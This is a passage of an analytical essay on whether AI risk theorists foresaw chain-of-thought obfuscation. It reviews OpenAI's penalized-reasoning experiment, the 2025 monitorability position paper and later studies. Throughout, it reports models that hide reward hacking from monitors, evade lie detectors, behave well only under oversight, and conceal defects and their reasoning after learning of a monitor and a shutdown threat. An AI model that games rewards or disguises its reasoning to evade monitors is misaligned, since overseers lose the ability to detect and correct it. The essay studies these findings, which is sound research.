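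Baker's team didn't cite Yudkowsky's theory, but that is no reason to deny it credit. Whether a result supports a claim depends on what the claim led people to expect, not on whether the experimenters believed it. If the team had never heard of Yudkowsky, the result might even be slightly more trustworthy as a test of his idea, because they would have had no reason to look for that result.

The researchers had another reason to welcome the result, because it supported OpenAI's case for hiding its models' reasoning from users, a policy that also protected the company from competitors. But they prominently reported the early improvement, which people determined to justify the policy would have been tempted to leave out.

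### How severe the test was

If Baker's team had stopped training early, they would have reported that penalizing bad thoughts makes an agent more honest and more capable. The later results went against the view of someone with faith in training, who would have expected that early result and might have expected it to continue.

But the conditions favored hiding. Skipping a test takes one line of code, so the agent could cheat without writing out a plan. The monitor couldn't see the agent's actions, and a successful cheat still earned reward. An engineer who knew this in advance would probably have predicted obfuscation, given enough training. A riskier test would have used a cheat that requires many steps of written reasoning.

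The experiment is therefore good evidence that obfuscation can happen in a capable reasoning model under ordinary reinforcement learning, but much weaker evidence about how often it will happen. A company would normally let its monitor see the agent's actions too, as Baker's team did when they monitored their frontier model. Seeing the actions would have exposed the crude hacks in the experiment, though it might not expose a cheat like the route planner's, where the code looks innocent.

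The evidence is also narrow. The tasks all involved programming, and the charts compare one penalized agent with one baseline agent. OpenAI's announcement doesn't say how many times the experiment was repeated. Reinforcement learning can turn out differently when only the order of the training tasks changes. For this reason, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, ran each of their experiments ten times and counted how many runs ended in reward hacking. They found that it could emerge earlier in some runs than in others. When OpenAI's agent began to hide its cheating may therefore not mean much by itself.

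Wong and colleagues also point out that OpenAI's environments were closed source, so other researchers couldn't repeat the experiment on the same tasks and had to build their own. Later experiments reproduced the effect but also found exceptions to it.

Someone who had read the 2022 texts carefully and then learned how Baker's team planned to train the agent would have expected some better behavior and some better-hidden misbehavior, based on item 27. Both occurred. They would also have expected, based on Roger's post, that the agent would hide information if the information helped it earn reward. This is a success for the general claim, and it didn't depend on knowing the result.

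None of the earlier texts predicted that the model's behavior would improve before it began hiding its cheating. The closest thing to such a forecast is the rise and fall in the curves that Gao and colleagues measured, but nobody had used those curves to make a dated forecast about chains of thought. Nobody had estimated how much training would cause the shift, or predicted that the monitor would miss almost all of the remaining cheating. A mixture of open and hidden cheating would have fitted item 27 equally well.

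The baseline agent is also evidence, although the first readers paid it little attention. OpenAI trained it without penalizing its reasoning, and it wrote in plain English that it intended to cheat, which is not what Roger had expected from reinforcement learning on final answers. Anyone who credits Roger with predicting the penalized agent should also count the baseline agent against him.

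## The July 2025 position paper and how the surprise was absorbed

In July 2025, four months after OpenAI reported its experiment on penalizing bad thoughts, 41 researchers published a paper about keeping AI reasoning readable. They came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and from the UK's AI Security Institute, universities and safety groups. Four other experts endorsed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Roger, who had expected reinforcement learning to make models' thoughts opaque, co-wrote it, as did Kokotajlo and Hubinger, but nobody from MIRI signed.

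Korbak and colleagues were mainly giving advice to developers, but their paper is also the best record of how the middle of the field took in the surprise. They treated readable reasoning as useful but incomplete, and thought it might not last.

### Why the text might give a model away

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a chain of thought might reveal what a model intends. The model has to write its reasoning down on hard tasks, which they call necessity, and it often does so on easier tasks even though it doesn't have to, which they call propensity.

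The argument about serial depth implies that a model has to write out part of any long enough chain of reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think that many of the worst things an AI could do, such as sabotage or copying itself out of a company's computers unnoticed, would take enough planning that the model would have to write some of it down.

This argument shows that the notes would exist, but not that anyone could read them, since a model might give ordinary words private meanings. Korbak and colleagues reply that because models first learn from human writing, they tend to use words in their notes as people do. They call the combined claim the "externalized reasoning property", which holds that on sufficiently difficult tasks, transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory, and that people can understand it by default. The claim about working memory is close to a theorem, but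 people's ability to understand the chain of thought is an observation about the models of 2025.

Propensity is a weaker basis for monitoring than necessity, because training can change a habit. The route planner's four-line cheat, for example, needs hardly any working out, so if the model still writes that the timed run repeats the warm-up, it does so out of habit. Korbak and colleagues admitted that nobody knew how much of monitoring's success so far came from each.

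The distinction helps explain OpenAI's March result. The agent didn't need to write "Let's hack" to carry out its one-line hacks, so the experiment tested how easily training removes the habit of writing such statements. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) credits Scott Emmons, another author of the July paper, and his colleagues with showing that sufficiently hard tasks force models to reveal their reasoning.

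### Four threats and where they came from

Korbak and colleagues listed four ways in which developers could lose this advantage.

Reinforcement learning might make chain-of-thought text drift away from readable language. Older training methods relied almost entirely on data that people had written or rated. Rewarding a model only for right answers puts less pressure on it to keep its reasoning intelligible, and the problem might grow as companies do more of this training.

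Developers might also shape the reasoning directly by grading it, a practice called process supervision. They might want it to be shorter or better argued, to follow a certain style, or to leave out offensive content.

Training could put pressure on the reasoning indirectly even if nobody graded it. The same network writes both the reasoning and the answer, so training it to give answers that look good may also change its reasoning. If the people who rate answers can see the chain of thought, they may reward agreeable reasoning. Fixing the bugs that a monitor finds can also add pressure, as Baker's team had warned.

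The remaining threat is a new architecture that lets a model reason through many steps in its internal numbers, called latent reasoning. Such a model might not have to write down any of its thoughts.

| Threat | Basis of the argument | Evidence by July 2025 | Still a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Rewards for right answers don't require clear text | Experiments from 2020 and 2022 in which models drifted from English; R1-Zero's mixed languages | More training will make it much worse |
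| Direct pressure | Goodhart's law | OpenAI's March experiment | It will happen in frontier training, and when developers grade length or style |
| Indirect pressure | Goodhart's law, and a network shared by reasoning and answers | Very little | Nearly all of it |
| Latent reasoning | Architecture and cost | Research prototypes from 2024 and 2025 | Leading companies will adopt it |

Goodhart's law therefore explains only two of the threats. The argument about drift would apply even if nobody had ever used the text as a measure of anything, though drift could be called a case of extremal Goodhart. Latent reasoning would end this kind of monitoring even if no developer had ever penalized a model's thoughts. An engineer could have foreseen this threat from a diagram of the transformer and some idea of how much computation it takes to generate text.

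The threats also have different effects. Latent reasoning removes a model's need to write its reasoning down, while drift leaves the written reasoning in place but makes it hard to read. Training pressure on the chain of thought mainly makes a model less likely to admit misbehavior there, although a model that needs to reason in writing might learn to disguise what it writes.

Korbak and colleagues mention the danger most particular to AI risk theory under limitations, separately from the other four. They write that a future model that understands its situation might stop itself from thinking out loud, or deliberately obscure the reasoning it has to write. They treat this as a possibility that researchers should test for, even in models that nobody has trained against a monitor.

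### What was still a prediction

The paper cites only one piece of evidence on direct pressure, OpenAI's March experiment. Five of that experiment's nine authors also signed the July paper, including Baker, one of the July paper's three senior authors. They already knew the result and used it in the paper, so it can't also count as support for the July warning.

The remaining forecast was that if companies graded their leading models' reasoning during real training, the text would become a worse guide to what those models were doing. But Korbak and colleagues wrote only that such grading "might" have this effect, and they left open what kinds of pressure do damage and how much it takes. They also accepted that a developer could reasonably give up a little monitorability if process supervision made a model dramatically better behaved. Their caution is honest, but a forecast that something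 might happen, with no amounts given, is very hard to prove wrong.

Korbak and colleagues' point about a shared network is a better candidate for a heuristic prediction. The March experiment had penalized the reasoning itself, so it couldn't show what happens to the reasoning when developers penalize only answers. Korbak and colleagues proposed a way that pressure on answers would spread to the reasoning, and *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* later reported the effect. Korbak and colleagues hedged this claim too, but someone who thought reasoning was safe as long as nobody graded it would have expected a different result.

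A sceptic could point out that the field had not always advised leaving the reasoning alone. In 2022 and 2023, some safety researchers favored process supervision because it would teach models to act for reasons that people approve of. Korbak and colleagues cite *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a 2023 OpenAI paper about grading each step of a mathematical solution, as an example of the method. Baker, Sutskever and John Schulman were among its authors, and Sutskever and Schulman both endorsed the July paper.

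Researchers disagree about how common that earlier view was. Some people at OpenAI had argued for rewarding only outcomes in order to protect the chain of thought, and grading a step of algebra for correctness is very different from penalizing a thought about cheating. Still, the field's general guidance was compatible with both grading reasoning steps and rewarding only outcomes. Outcome-based training won out because it worked better and left the text mostly readable, and the theory had predicted neither result.

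The advice then spread faster than the evidence for it. In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum recommended that, "all else equal," developers avoid training chains of thought to look nice and prefer architectures that need written text for long reasoning. It supported its claim that monitorability is fragile by citing the March experiment and the July paper, which had relied on the March experiment for its evidence about direct pressure on chains of thought.

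### Readable for now

Some writers concluded that they had been wrong mainly about timing. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how a fictional company called OpenBrain might build superhuman AI. It came out on April 3, about three weeks after OpenAI's experiment. In the story, OpenBrain's automated researchers make a breakthrough in March 2027, and its next model reasons partly in "neuralese", vectors that go straight back into the model's early layers without first becoming words.

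The attraction of feeding a vector back into the network is that it could carry over 1,000 times more information than a token. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits, roughly the size of a single number in the network, and a vector contains several thousand such numbers. The authors compare an ordinary model to a person with short-term memory loss who has to keep writing everything down.

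Kokotajlo and his coauthors also explained why companies had apparently not done this already. When a transformer trains on existing text, it can practise predicting every word of a sentence at once, because the earlier words are already there. If each step also needs the vector from the step before, the model must process the sentence one token at a time, which wastes expensive computing power. They guessed that the gain in performance was still too small to justify this, and forecast that research would make it worthwhile by April 2027.

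*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* lists considerations on both sides. In the limit, latent reasoning is strictly more powerful than reasoning in text. But people had put significant effort into it without producing a model that worked at scale, and greater depth makes a large model slower to respond.

A theorist who says that readable reasoning won't last, without giving a date, is making an excuse. With a date and a mechanism, the claim isn't ad hoc in Lakatos's plainest sense, because it predicts something new. *My AI Predictions for 2027* makes the opposite prediction, that language models will still be reasoning in text at the end of that year. Thirteen users of the forecasting site Metaculus answered *When will an AI model using neuralese recurrence be first released* (2025). Their median date was June 2027, with about a 10% chance that no such model would be released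 before 2030. Thirteen people are too few to tell us much about the right answer, but their forecasts show that the theorist's prediction was neither eccentric nor certain to come true.

*AI 2027* allows for the possibility that latent reasoning doesn't arrive. In that case, it suggests, models might learn to think in artificial languages, or companies might train English reasoning to look nice until the models become good at passing each other hidden messages. Either would fit its story equally well. But it also says that the first AIs to automate AI research might still think in mostly faithful English, which would make misaligned aims much easier to notice and the story "importantly different and more optimistic". This commits *AI 2027* to a less worried view if readable reasoning lasts long enough.

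*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on the things they could measure was running at about 65% of the forecast pace, which they later revised to around 75%. If latent reasoning is delayed in the same proportion, the forecast date of March 2027 moves to roughly October 2027 at the 75% pace or March 2028 at the 65% pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo have also explained that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI and that their median estimates were later, so missing the March 2027 date would not count for much against them.

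By December 2026 the date had not arrived. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explained that OpenAI insisted Astra was not a neuralese model, despite its reported recurrent depth. *13 Arguments* defines neuralese as reasoning in "long opaque chains of recurrence", and Astra's looping presumably does not meet that definition.

If leading companies do switch to latent reasoning, the argument about cost will deserve most of the credit for predicting it. The forecast doesn't follow from asking how a system could score well without doing its job, so even if it proves correct, Lakatos might have called it ad hoc in the sense he applied to Planck's formula.

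### Unfaithful but informative

Other researchers doubted that the text had ever shown the real reasoning, a doubt that is older than reasoning models. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* traces much of this doubt to two papers from 2023. In one, Miles Turpin and colleagues added a biasing feature to some questions and found that it changed the models' answers, although the chains of thought never mentioned it.

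Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* reported similar problems in reasoning models. Models trained on tasks with a built-in exploit learned to use it, but on most of these tasks their reasoning almost never mentioned it. Training on outcomes made the reasoning a little more faithful, but the benefit soon levelled off.

*AI CoT reasoning is often unfaithful* questions whether the trained behavior was reward hacking. The reward depended on hidden information in the question and not on the right answer, so the model may have learned that its job was to justify an answer it was given. The justification would still be a false account of its reasoning, but a model could learn to write one without any aims of its own.

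The result seems to conflict with OpenAI's experiment, in which the agent wrote out its hacks in plain English until researchers penalized it. Needing to reason in writing can't explain the difference, because both kinds of cheating were short and easy. The two groups' models apparently differed in how habitually they wrote down their cheating, which is a good reason not to rely on them doing so.

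A reader who commented on Anthropic's post about the study thought it shouldn't much reduce confidence in monitoring. Noticing a hint or a simple hack takes so little reasoning that a model can do it in a single forward pass. The commenter hoped monitoring would work in harder cases, such as when a model first works out that it should behave well in training to avoid being changed, or plans how to attack without getting caught.

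METR, an organization that tests what AI models can do, replied along similar lines on August 8, 2025, in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*. METR accepted that people can't take everything in a chain of thought at face value, but thought that complete faithfulness was a very high bar that most safety work might not need. It suggested treating the text as a tool the model uses for memory and planning, more than as a story the model tells about itself. METR's experiments suggested that the text might contain enough information for monitoring in practice, even if it was incomplete.

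The warnings about unfaithfulness applied to a good deal of published research. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimated that almost a quarter of recent papers using chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on autonomous systems, the share was 63% (17 of 27). Accepting a medical or driving system's written reasons as its actual reasons requires a much stronger assumption than searching the text for signs of cheating.

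The claim that chain-of-thought is unfaithful supports the old expectation of opacity only in its strong form, that the text has little to do with the computation. If that were true, a monitor should gain little from reading the text, but OpenAI's 2025 evaluations found otherwise. In Lakatos's terms, the strong form is ad hoc because its new prediction failed. The weak form, that the text leaves things out, is true and supported by evidence, but it doesn't make the earlier theorists right about unreadable thought.

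Defenders of monitoring had also lowered their standard, from faithful text to useful text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* describes monitorability as a concrete alternative to faithfulness, and measures how easy the text is to follow and how much of the necessary reasoning it contains. This change would also be an excuse if no evidence could count against it, but experimenters can test it by varying how much thought a task requires. Monitors should do well when misbehavior takes a lot of thought and badly when it takes little. OpenAI found very low monitorability for sycophancy, which fits this expectation because flattering someone takes hardly any planning.

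### Yudkowsky and Soares in 2025

A third group thought readable reasoning was real but irrelevant, because it wouldn't help with a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares set out their wider case in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and an online supplement. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) quote both at length in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* to attack them. The three critics work at Mechanize, an AI company, and begin by noting that their opponents think this work will destroy the world.

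In one of the quoted passages, Yudkowsky and Soares restate Yudkowsky's 2022 point about the first try as a gap between AIs too weak to kill everyone and AIs that could. Reading a model's thoughts would be one more method that people had tested only on the weaker AIs. The point predates reasoning models, so it wasn't invented to accommodate them, but they don't support it either.

Korbak and colleagues partly agree. They warn that monitoring may stop working in more advanced models, and recommend it only as an addition to other safety research. The two sides disagree about how much people can learn before the gap, and whether there will be a sharp one.

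The supplement also argues that when an AI insists it is friendly, this is weak evidence about its internal state, because developers trained it "over and over and over until it said that sort of thing". This is a good argument, and an instance of Goodhart's law. But it also helps the other side, because if training for friendliness makes friendly answers weak evidence, then a chain of thought that nobody has trained to sound friendly should be stronger evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares can still say that a sufficiently clever model would disguise its thoughts without any such training, but they would then need some reason to think that this applies to the model in question.

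### The charge that no result could refute the theory

Barnett and his coauthors think this style of argument can be made to fit any evidence. They write that a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent AIs. They accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of failing to foresee language models, or how easily such models could be made to behave in a friendly way, and then insisting that the theory had been compatible with both all along.

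They compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone. Many motives could lead someone to share food, but nobody should believe in a plot without specific evidence of one. They also object to the evidence Yudkowsky and Soares offer for "alien drives" in AI, which includes models that blackmail, cheat on programming tasks or flatter users. People do all of these things, so Barnett and colleagues think the list fits "human drives" better.

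They don't discuss chains of thought, but the charge is easy to extend. If models had reasoned in vectors, theorists would have said that AI minds were alien, as expected. When models write down plans to cheat, theorists can call it evidence of misalignment. When models write nothing suspicious, theorists can say they may be hiding it, and when models stop writing suspicious things after a penalty, theorists can cite Goodhart's law. Theorists who count each of these results as support for their theory aren't learning from any of them.

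Probability theory sets a limit on this. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a model has bad aims. You expect a monitor to find incriminating reasoning 20% of the time, and finding it would raise your estimate to 80%. Your estimate after finding nothing, x, then has to satisfy

0.5 = 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × x

which makes x 42.5%. Clean reasoning should reassure you a little. Anyone who treats a confession as bad news but isn't reassured at all by its absence is counting the evidence on one side only.

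The same calculation shows when it is reasonable to discount clean text. If developers have penalized bad thoughts so heavily that you would expect a monitor to find something only 1% of the time, clean reasoning lowers the estimate from 50% to 49.7%. A theorist can therefore fairly treat clean text as strong evidence in one model and almost none in another, but only if the difference depends on something people can check, such as how the developers trained the model, and not on whether the text was clean.

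The best reply to the charge is that a theory is testable only against a rival that makes different predictions. Someone who predicted powerful AI agents decades ago took a risk compared with people who thought such agents impossible. An optimist who also expected powerful agents, but thought they would be harmless, disagreed with that person about little that could be tested before the agents existed. If the two theories agree about everything people can observe so far, the optimist's is just as hard to test as the pessimist's.

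That reply has a limit, because a theory that permits every outcome doesn't become testable when a rival makes a bold claim. The reply works better for some writers than for others. Kokotajlo and his coauthors gave a month for latent reasoning and named an outcome that would make them more optimistic. Korbak and colleagues described, though cautiously, threats that researchers could look for. The charge of permitting every outcome fits Yudkowsky and Soares much better, at least where they say that current models are too noisy a source of evidence to learn much from.

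A claim can be hard to test and still be true. If an AI would reveal dangerous aims only once it was strong enough to win, evidence would be scarce even if everyone had behaved scientifically. Lakatos also never required a research programme's hard core to be refutable on its own. But scarce evidence is a poor basis for the confidence of Yudkowsky and Soares, who call it "vanishingly unlikely" that a mature AI's preferences would match people's.

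The critics' case also depends partly on readable reasoning. One of their arguments is that millions of people use AIs every day but "rarely, if ever" catch them plotting to kill everyone. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely people would be to notice such a plot. They would be much more likely to notice if models had to plan in text that monitors can read, and less likely if companies trained that text to look harmless.

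## Experiments that varied the pressure in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's March 2025 experiment tested one penalty on one kind of task, so it couldn't show when a penalty teaches a model to hide its reasoning and when it improves the model's behavior. By October 2026, other researchers had varied the penalty, the task and the model. Most used small open models, and many chose tasks with a known flaw so that they could count exactly how often the models cheated.

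### Penalties that conflict with the task

Training against a monitor might make a model's reasoning less useful simply by making the model worse at everything, including explaining itself. MacDermott and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Reasoning under Pressure* by controlling for the model's task accuracy. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, report that training models to work against a monitor still made them harder to monitor.

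In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, on three tasks that each offered a way to cheat. In the programming task, the model earned its reward by passing two tests it could see, and the researchers held back a third to check whether the code worked. In the mathematics task, a faulty checker accepted any negative number as well as the right answer. In the third task, the model translated mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and earned its reward if the Lean text had no syntax errors, even if it left out everything in the original statement.

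The researchers first rewarded only the result. Then they repeated the training with an extra reward whenever a monitor, which read only the question and the reasoning, judged the model honest. These are the figures at the end of training:

| Task | Cheating, result only | Monitor accuracy, result only | Cheating, monitor added | Monitor accuracy, monitor added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 95.7% | 92.5% | 72.0% | 28.5% |
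| Mathematics | 99.1% | 31.9% | 96.9% | 6.4% |
| Lean | 85.1% | 16.0% | 98.4% | 0.8% |

The programming task closely repeats OpenAI's result. With the monitor in the reward, the model cheated less and produced far more working programs (25% instead of 3%). It learned to cheat less for about the first 400 of 1,500 training steps, but then learned to evade the monitor and resumed cheating. By the end, the monitor's accuracy was about equal to the share of outputs without cheating, so it was probably missing nearly every cheat. In the Lean task, the penalty didn't reduce cheating.

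These experiments don't show how often a model would discover such cheats by itself. Before the programming runs, the researchers trained the model on a few examples of cheating, and in the mathematics task the prompt hinted at the negative answers.

Zhou and Tao also describe a 2026 proposal by Kaufmann and colleagues, which sorts rewards and penalties on reasoning by whether they are aligned with the reward for the outcome, orthogonal to it (neither affects the other), or in conflict with it. Suppose the route planner from earlier is penalized for writing about saving an old route. If it can pass the test by saving an old route, the penalty conflicts with the reward for passing. If the test uses a new route every time, the trick fails, and the penalty is aligned with the reward. A reward for reasoning in English would be largely orthogonal to the reward for passing. Kaufmann and colleagues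 found that conflicting rewards can preserve unwanted behavior while suppressing any discussion of it.

This sorting covers only part of what the toy calculation required. Even when the rewards conflict, the model may have no hidden way to cheat that works, or training may not find the one it has. When silent cheating succeeded only a fifth of the time, the rewards still conflicted, but honest work earned the most.

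Cundy and Gleave had already shown in May 2025, in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, that the same conflict can lead a model either to tell the truth or to evade a lie detector. They built 65,000 examples in which a model could answer truthfully or deceptively. In one, a finance chief asks whether anything has gone wrong with an app, and the model has a log showing that the app recommended unsuitable content to children. They set the reward at 2 for a lie that the detector missed, 1 for the truth and −1 for a lie that it caught.

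If the detector catches a share p of lies, lying earns on average

2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p

which is more than the truth earns only if p is below one third. A better detector therefore makes ordinary lying a losing choice, but a model can still profit if it finds lies that the detector tends to miss.

Some models trained by reinforcement learning, which learn from their own attempts, learned to evade the lie detector and lied in over 85% of their answers. But reinforcement learning produced honest models if the detector caught enough lies, or if the training kept the model close enough to its original behavior. Training on a fixed set of answers, which involves much less exploration, kept the rate of lying below 25% at realistic levels of detector accuracy. The detector used the model's internal activations instead of its chain of thought, so these results are only indirect evidence about monitors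 that read reasoning. They do support the point that a model has to find a hidden way to misbehave before training can reinforce it.

It also matters whether the model can do the task without writing out its reasoning. Anwar and colleagues rewarded two sizes of Qwen for solving simple equations while convincing a monitor that they would get the answer wrong. The smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, convinced the monitor almost every time by writing down less of its working, but its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 60%. The 7-billion-parameter model fooled the monitor almost completely without the same loss of accuracy. When the researchers warned the monitor to expect missing steps, the larger model took much longer but still fooled it 90% of the time. Two models are a small sample, but the results fit Roger's argument about consecutive steps, which implies that hiding reasoning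 reduces accuracy less when a model can do more of the work without writing.

### Obfuscation without a penalty on the reasoning

In the mathematics and Lean tasks, the monitor did badly even when the researchers rewarded only the result, which gave the model no reason to look honest. The model still wrote reasoning that looked genuine, often with correct steps, and then gave an answer that exploited the flaw. When Anwar and colleagues repeated the Lean task with Google's Gemma 4 12B, cheating rose from 6% to 83% during training and the monitor's accuracy fell from 73% to 17%.

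They analyze such failures using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another. Reading the reasoning can improve the accuracy of the best possible monitor by at most

√(2 × I)

where I is the mutual information between the reasoning and whatever the monitor is looking for, once the question is known. If I is 0.005, the improvement can't exceed 0.1, or 10 percentage points. A chain of thought can also contain plenty of information about the answer and none about the cheating. The route planner's reasoning might tell you which functions it will write without telling you that they are there to fool the test.

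The mathematics result probably arose because giving a negative number takes no working out, so the answer no longer depended on the reasoning. The reward also did not encourage the model to stop writing ordinary mathematics or to mention the trick. Korbak and colleagues' distinction between needing to reason in writing and merely tending to do so explains this better than Goodhart's law does. The reward did not depend on the text, so it did not spoil the text as a measure in the way that law describes.

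The failure was also partly due to the monitor, which accepted reasoning that looked honest. The model cheated on 99% of the mathematics problems, so a monitor that labeled every attempt as cheating would have been right 99% of the time. A developer who checked a few dozen answers by hand would have found the problem at once, although subtle cheating is harder to spot.

The reasoning was easy to read throughout. An automated judge gave the programming model's reasoning 4 out of 4 for legibility but only 0.8 for coverage, which measures how much of the reasoning behind the answer appears in the text. Adding the monitor to the reward raised coverage to 1.7 in the programming task and from 2.1 to 3.3 in the mathematics task, even though the monitor became much less accurate in both. A judge can therefore rate the text as more complete even when it has become less useful for detecting cheating.

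Rewarding only results doesn't always have this effect. In the programming task, the monitor was still 92.5% accurate after the model had learned to cheat nearly all the time. Similarly, OpenAI's unpenalized agent had written openly about its hacks. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) reports a more striking case, in which models increasingly behaved well only under oversight, even though their reinforcement learning did not reward scheming. A score for how much their behavior depended on oversight rose from 0.10 to 0.95 in a sales task, from 0.01 to 0.61 in a second task and from 0.18 to 0.43 in a third.

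Yet the reasoning became more revealing. The models broke the rules without giving any reason in 8% to 26% of cases before the training and in at most 1% afterwards. Many AI risk writers have warned of models that behave well only while someone is watching. These models did so, but when they obeyed under oversight, their reasoning nearly always showed that the oversight was why.

In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) studied ordinary training without a built-in cheat. They trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter version of R1, on mathematics, programming, science and following precise instructions. They rewarded only the accuracy and format of the answers. They tested monitorability mostly by adding hints to questions and having a monitor judge whether the hint had influenced the answer. The score was the share of influenced answers that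 the monitor caught, multiplied by the share of other answers that it cleared. A monitor that gets both right 80% of the time scores 0.64.

Monitorability usually improved quickly and then levelled off or slipped. On some of the tests, training on mathematics raised the score by 0.11 in the first 300 steps, but the score had fallen 0.04 from that peak by step 800. Training on all the subjects together raised it by 0.15 and then by another 0.09. Training on instruction following helped most consistently, even when it was added after other training. Problems that were too hard for the model helped least.

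Better performance on the tasks did not reliably make models easier to monitor. Xiong and colleagues also warn that part of the improvement in monitorability could be misleading. In the more monitorable models, attention to the question tended to be higher, while attention from the answer to the reasoning was often lower. A test based on hints in the question might therefore give a model a high score for staying close to the question, even if the written reasoning didn't produce the answer.

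A developer can also train final answers to look acceptable while leaving the reasoning out of the reward. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reported that this pressure can still spread to the reasoning. According to Zhou and Tao, Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026) later found in *Chain-of-thought obfuscation learned from output supervision can generalise to unseen tasks* that a model trained this way could also hide its reasoning on other tasks. A developer who penalizes bad answers in one kind of task may therefore lose useful reasoning in another.

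Models can even learn to hide their reasoning by training on documents about monitors. Haskins, Chughtai and Engels described such a case in March 2026, and Anwar, Bakker and colleagues reproduced it in *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026). They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on invented documents that taught it to conceal product defects from customers. Other documents described a monitor that read the model's reasoning and a threat to shut the model down if it was caught thinking about concealment. None of the documents showed disguised reasoning, and the training did not reward or penalize the chain of thought.

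In the reproduction, the original model admitted the defects 98.8% of the time. The trained model denied them in 55.6% of its answers, and the monitor caught only 39.5% of those denials. The training documents had taught the model to conceal defects, but it seems to have inferred from a description of the monitor that it should also conceal its reasoning. Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to the deliberate hiding that AI risk writers expected from a model that understands its situation. Goodhart's law explains the result only if the model itself is treated as the one gaming the measure.

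### Rewards that keep reasoning readable or informative

DeepSeek had put pressure on a chain of thought two months before OpenAI published its experiment. To test the reward that kept R1 from mixing languages, DeepSeek trained a smaller model with and without it. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the smaller model kept consistently to the intended language with the reward, but did so less and less as training went on without it. The reward left the model about as good at mathematics and made it slightly worse at programming.

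This reward ignores what the words mean. A model can satisfy it while writing openly about cheating, so it doesn't encourage the model to hide anything. But DeepSeek's test measured only language and performance, and a chain of thought in perfect English can still leave out important reasoning. When DeepSeek trained R1 to be helpful, it graded only the final summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning.

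Penalizing length can remove information from a model's reasoning. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues rewarded GPT-OSS-120B for shorter reasoning whenever its answer was correct. They scored the reasoning from 0 to 4 on a combination of legibility and coverage. After 200 training steps, the score on difficult science questions had fallen modestly, from 3.79 to 3.48. The model had no cheating to hide. It presumably left out steps it could do without, but a monitor might have needed some of them.

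Developers can also reward reasoning for being informative, for example by rewarding a model when a monitor correctly judges whether it cheated. MacDermott and colleagues found that this produced limited and inconsistent gains. A similar reward worked much better in the information-theory study, where the monitor ended up right 94% of the time in the programming and mathematics tasks. But this method requires knowing whether each attempt was a cheat, and a developer who knew that could usually reward honest work directly.

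The information-theory study therefore proposed a reward that doesn't need to know what counts as cheating. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a question. For each answer, the reward is

log P(answer after its own reasoning) − log (average P(answer after each attempt's reasoning))

divided by the length of the answer. Here P is the probability that the model gives to that answer. If an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and an average of 0.2 across all 16 chains of thought, the difference is log 4, or about 1.39. If the model would give the same negative number whatever it had written, the difference is zero.

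Anwar and colleagues added this reward to training that still used the monitor's verdict. The added reward discouraged reasoning that had nothing to do with the model's answer. Cheating fell to 12% in the programming task, where the monitor was right 89% of the time, and to 1% in the mathematics task, where it was right 94% of the time. The Lean result was weaker, with 26% cheating and a monitor that was right only 51% of the time. Because the model was still under pressure to look honest and cheating still earned the task reward, this is good evidence that training against a monitor need not lead to obfuscation.

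*Monitorability Is Trainable* uses a version of this reward to repair models that have already learned to hide their reasoning. The method also limits how far the model can change what it does after a given piece of reasoning, because the model might otherwise give its words new private meanings. The repair worked best on the model that had learned from documents to conceal defects. Its denials fell from 55.6% to 24.5% of answers, and the share of them that the monitor caught rose from 39.5% to 93.1%. Uncaught denials therefore fell from about 34% of all answers to about 2%.

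Repairing a model that had learned to evade a monitor directly was harder. In the programming task, recall rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, so the monitor still missed most of the remaining cheats. Cheating fell from 86% to 27%, and working programs rose from 11% to 49%. The model had mostly switched to honest solutions instead of admitting to the same cheats. That is a good outcome, but weaker evidence that a developer could use this method to find out what a misbehaving model was thinking.

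Training can exploit the reward for informative reasoning, because the reward is calculated from the model's own probabilities and a code that only the model understands can score highly. Something like this happened in one of five equation runs with the smaller Qwen model, where the score rose higher than in any other run while the reasoning became unreadable to the monitor. The model also became much worse at the equations, which suggests that it couldn't yet write this way and reason well at the same time.

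Anwar and colleagues also described the reward to GPT-OSS-120B in the prompt to see whether the model would exploit it. In one version, the share of chains of thought that repeated the answer at least twice rose from 4% to 55%. But a judge found deliberate attempts to exploit the reward in only about 1% of cases, and the average score changed little. The training lasted only 500 steps, so Goodhart's law might still apply to this reward under heavier use.

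### How far the prediction survives

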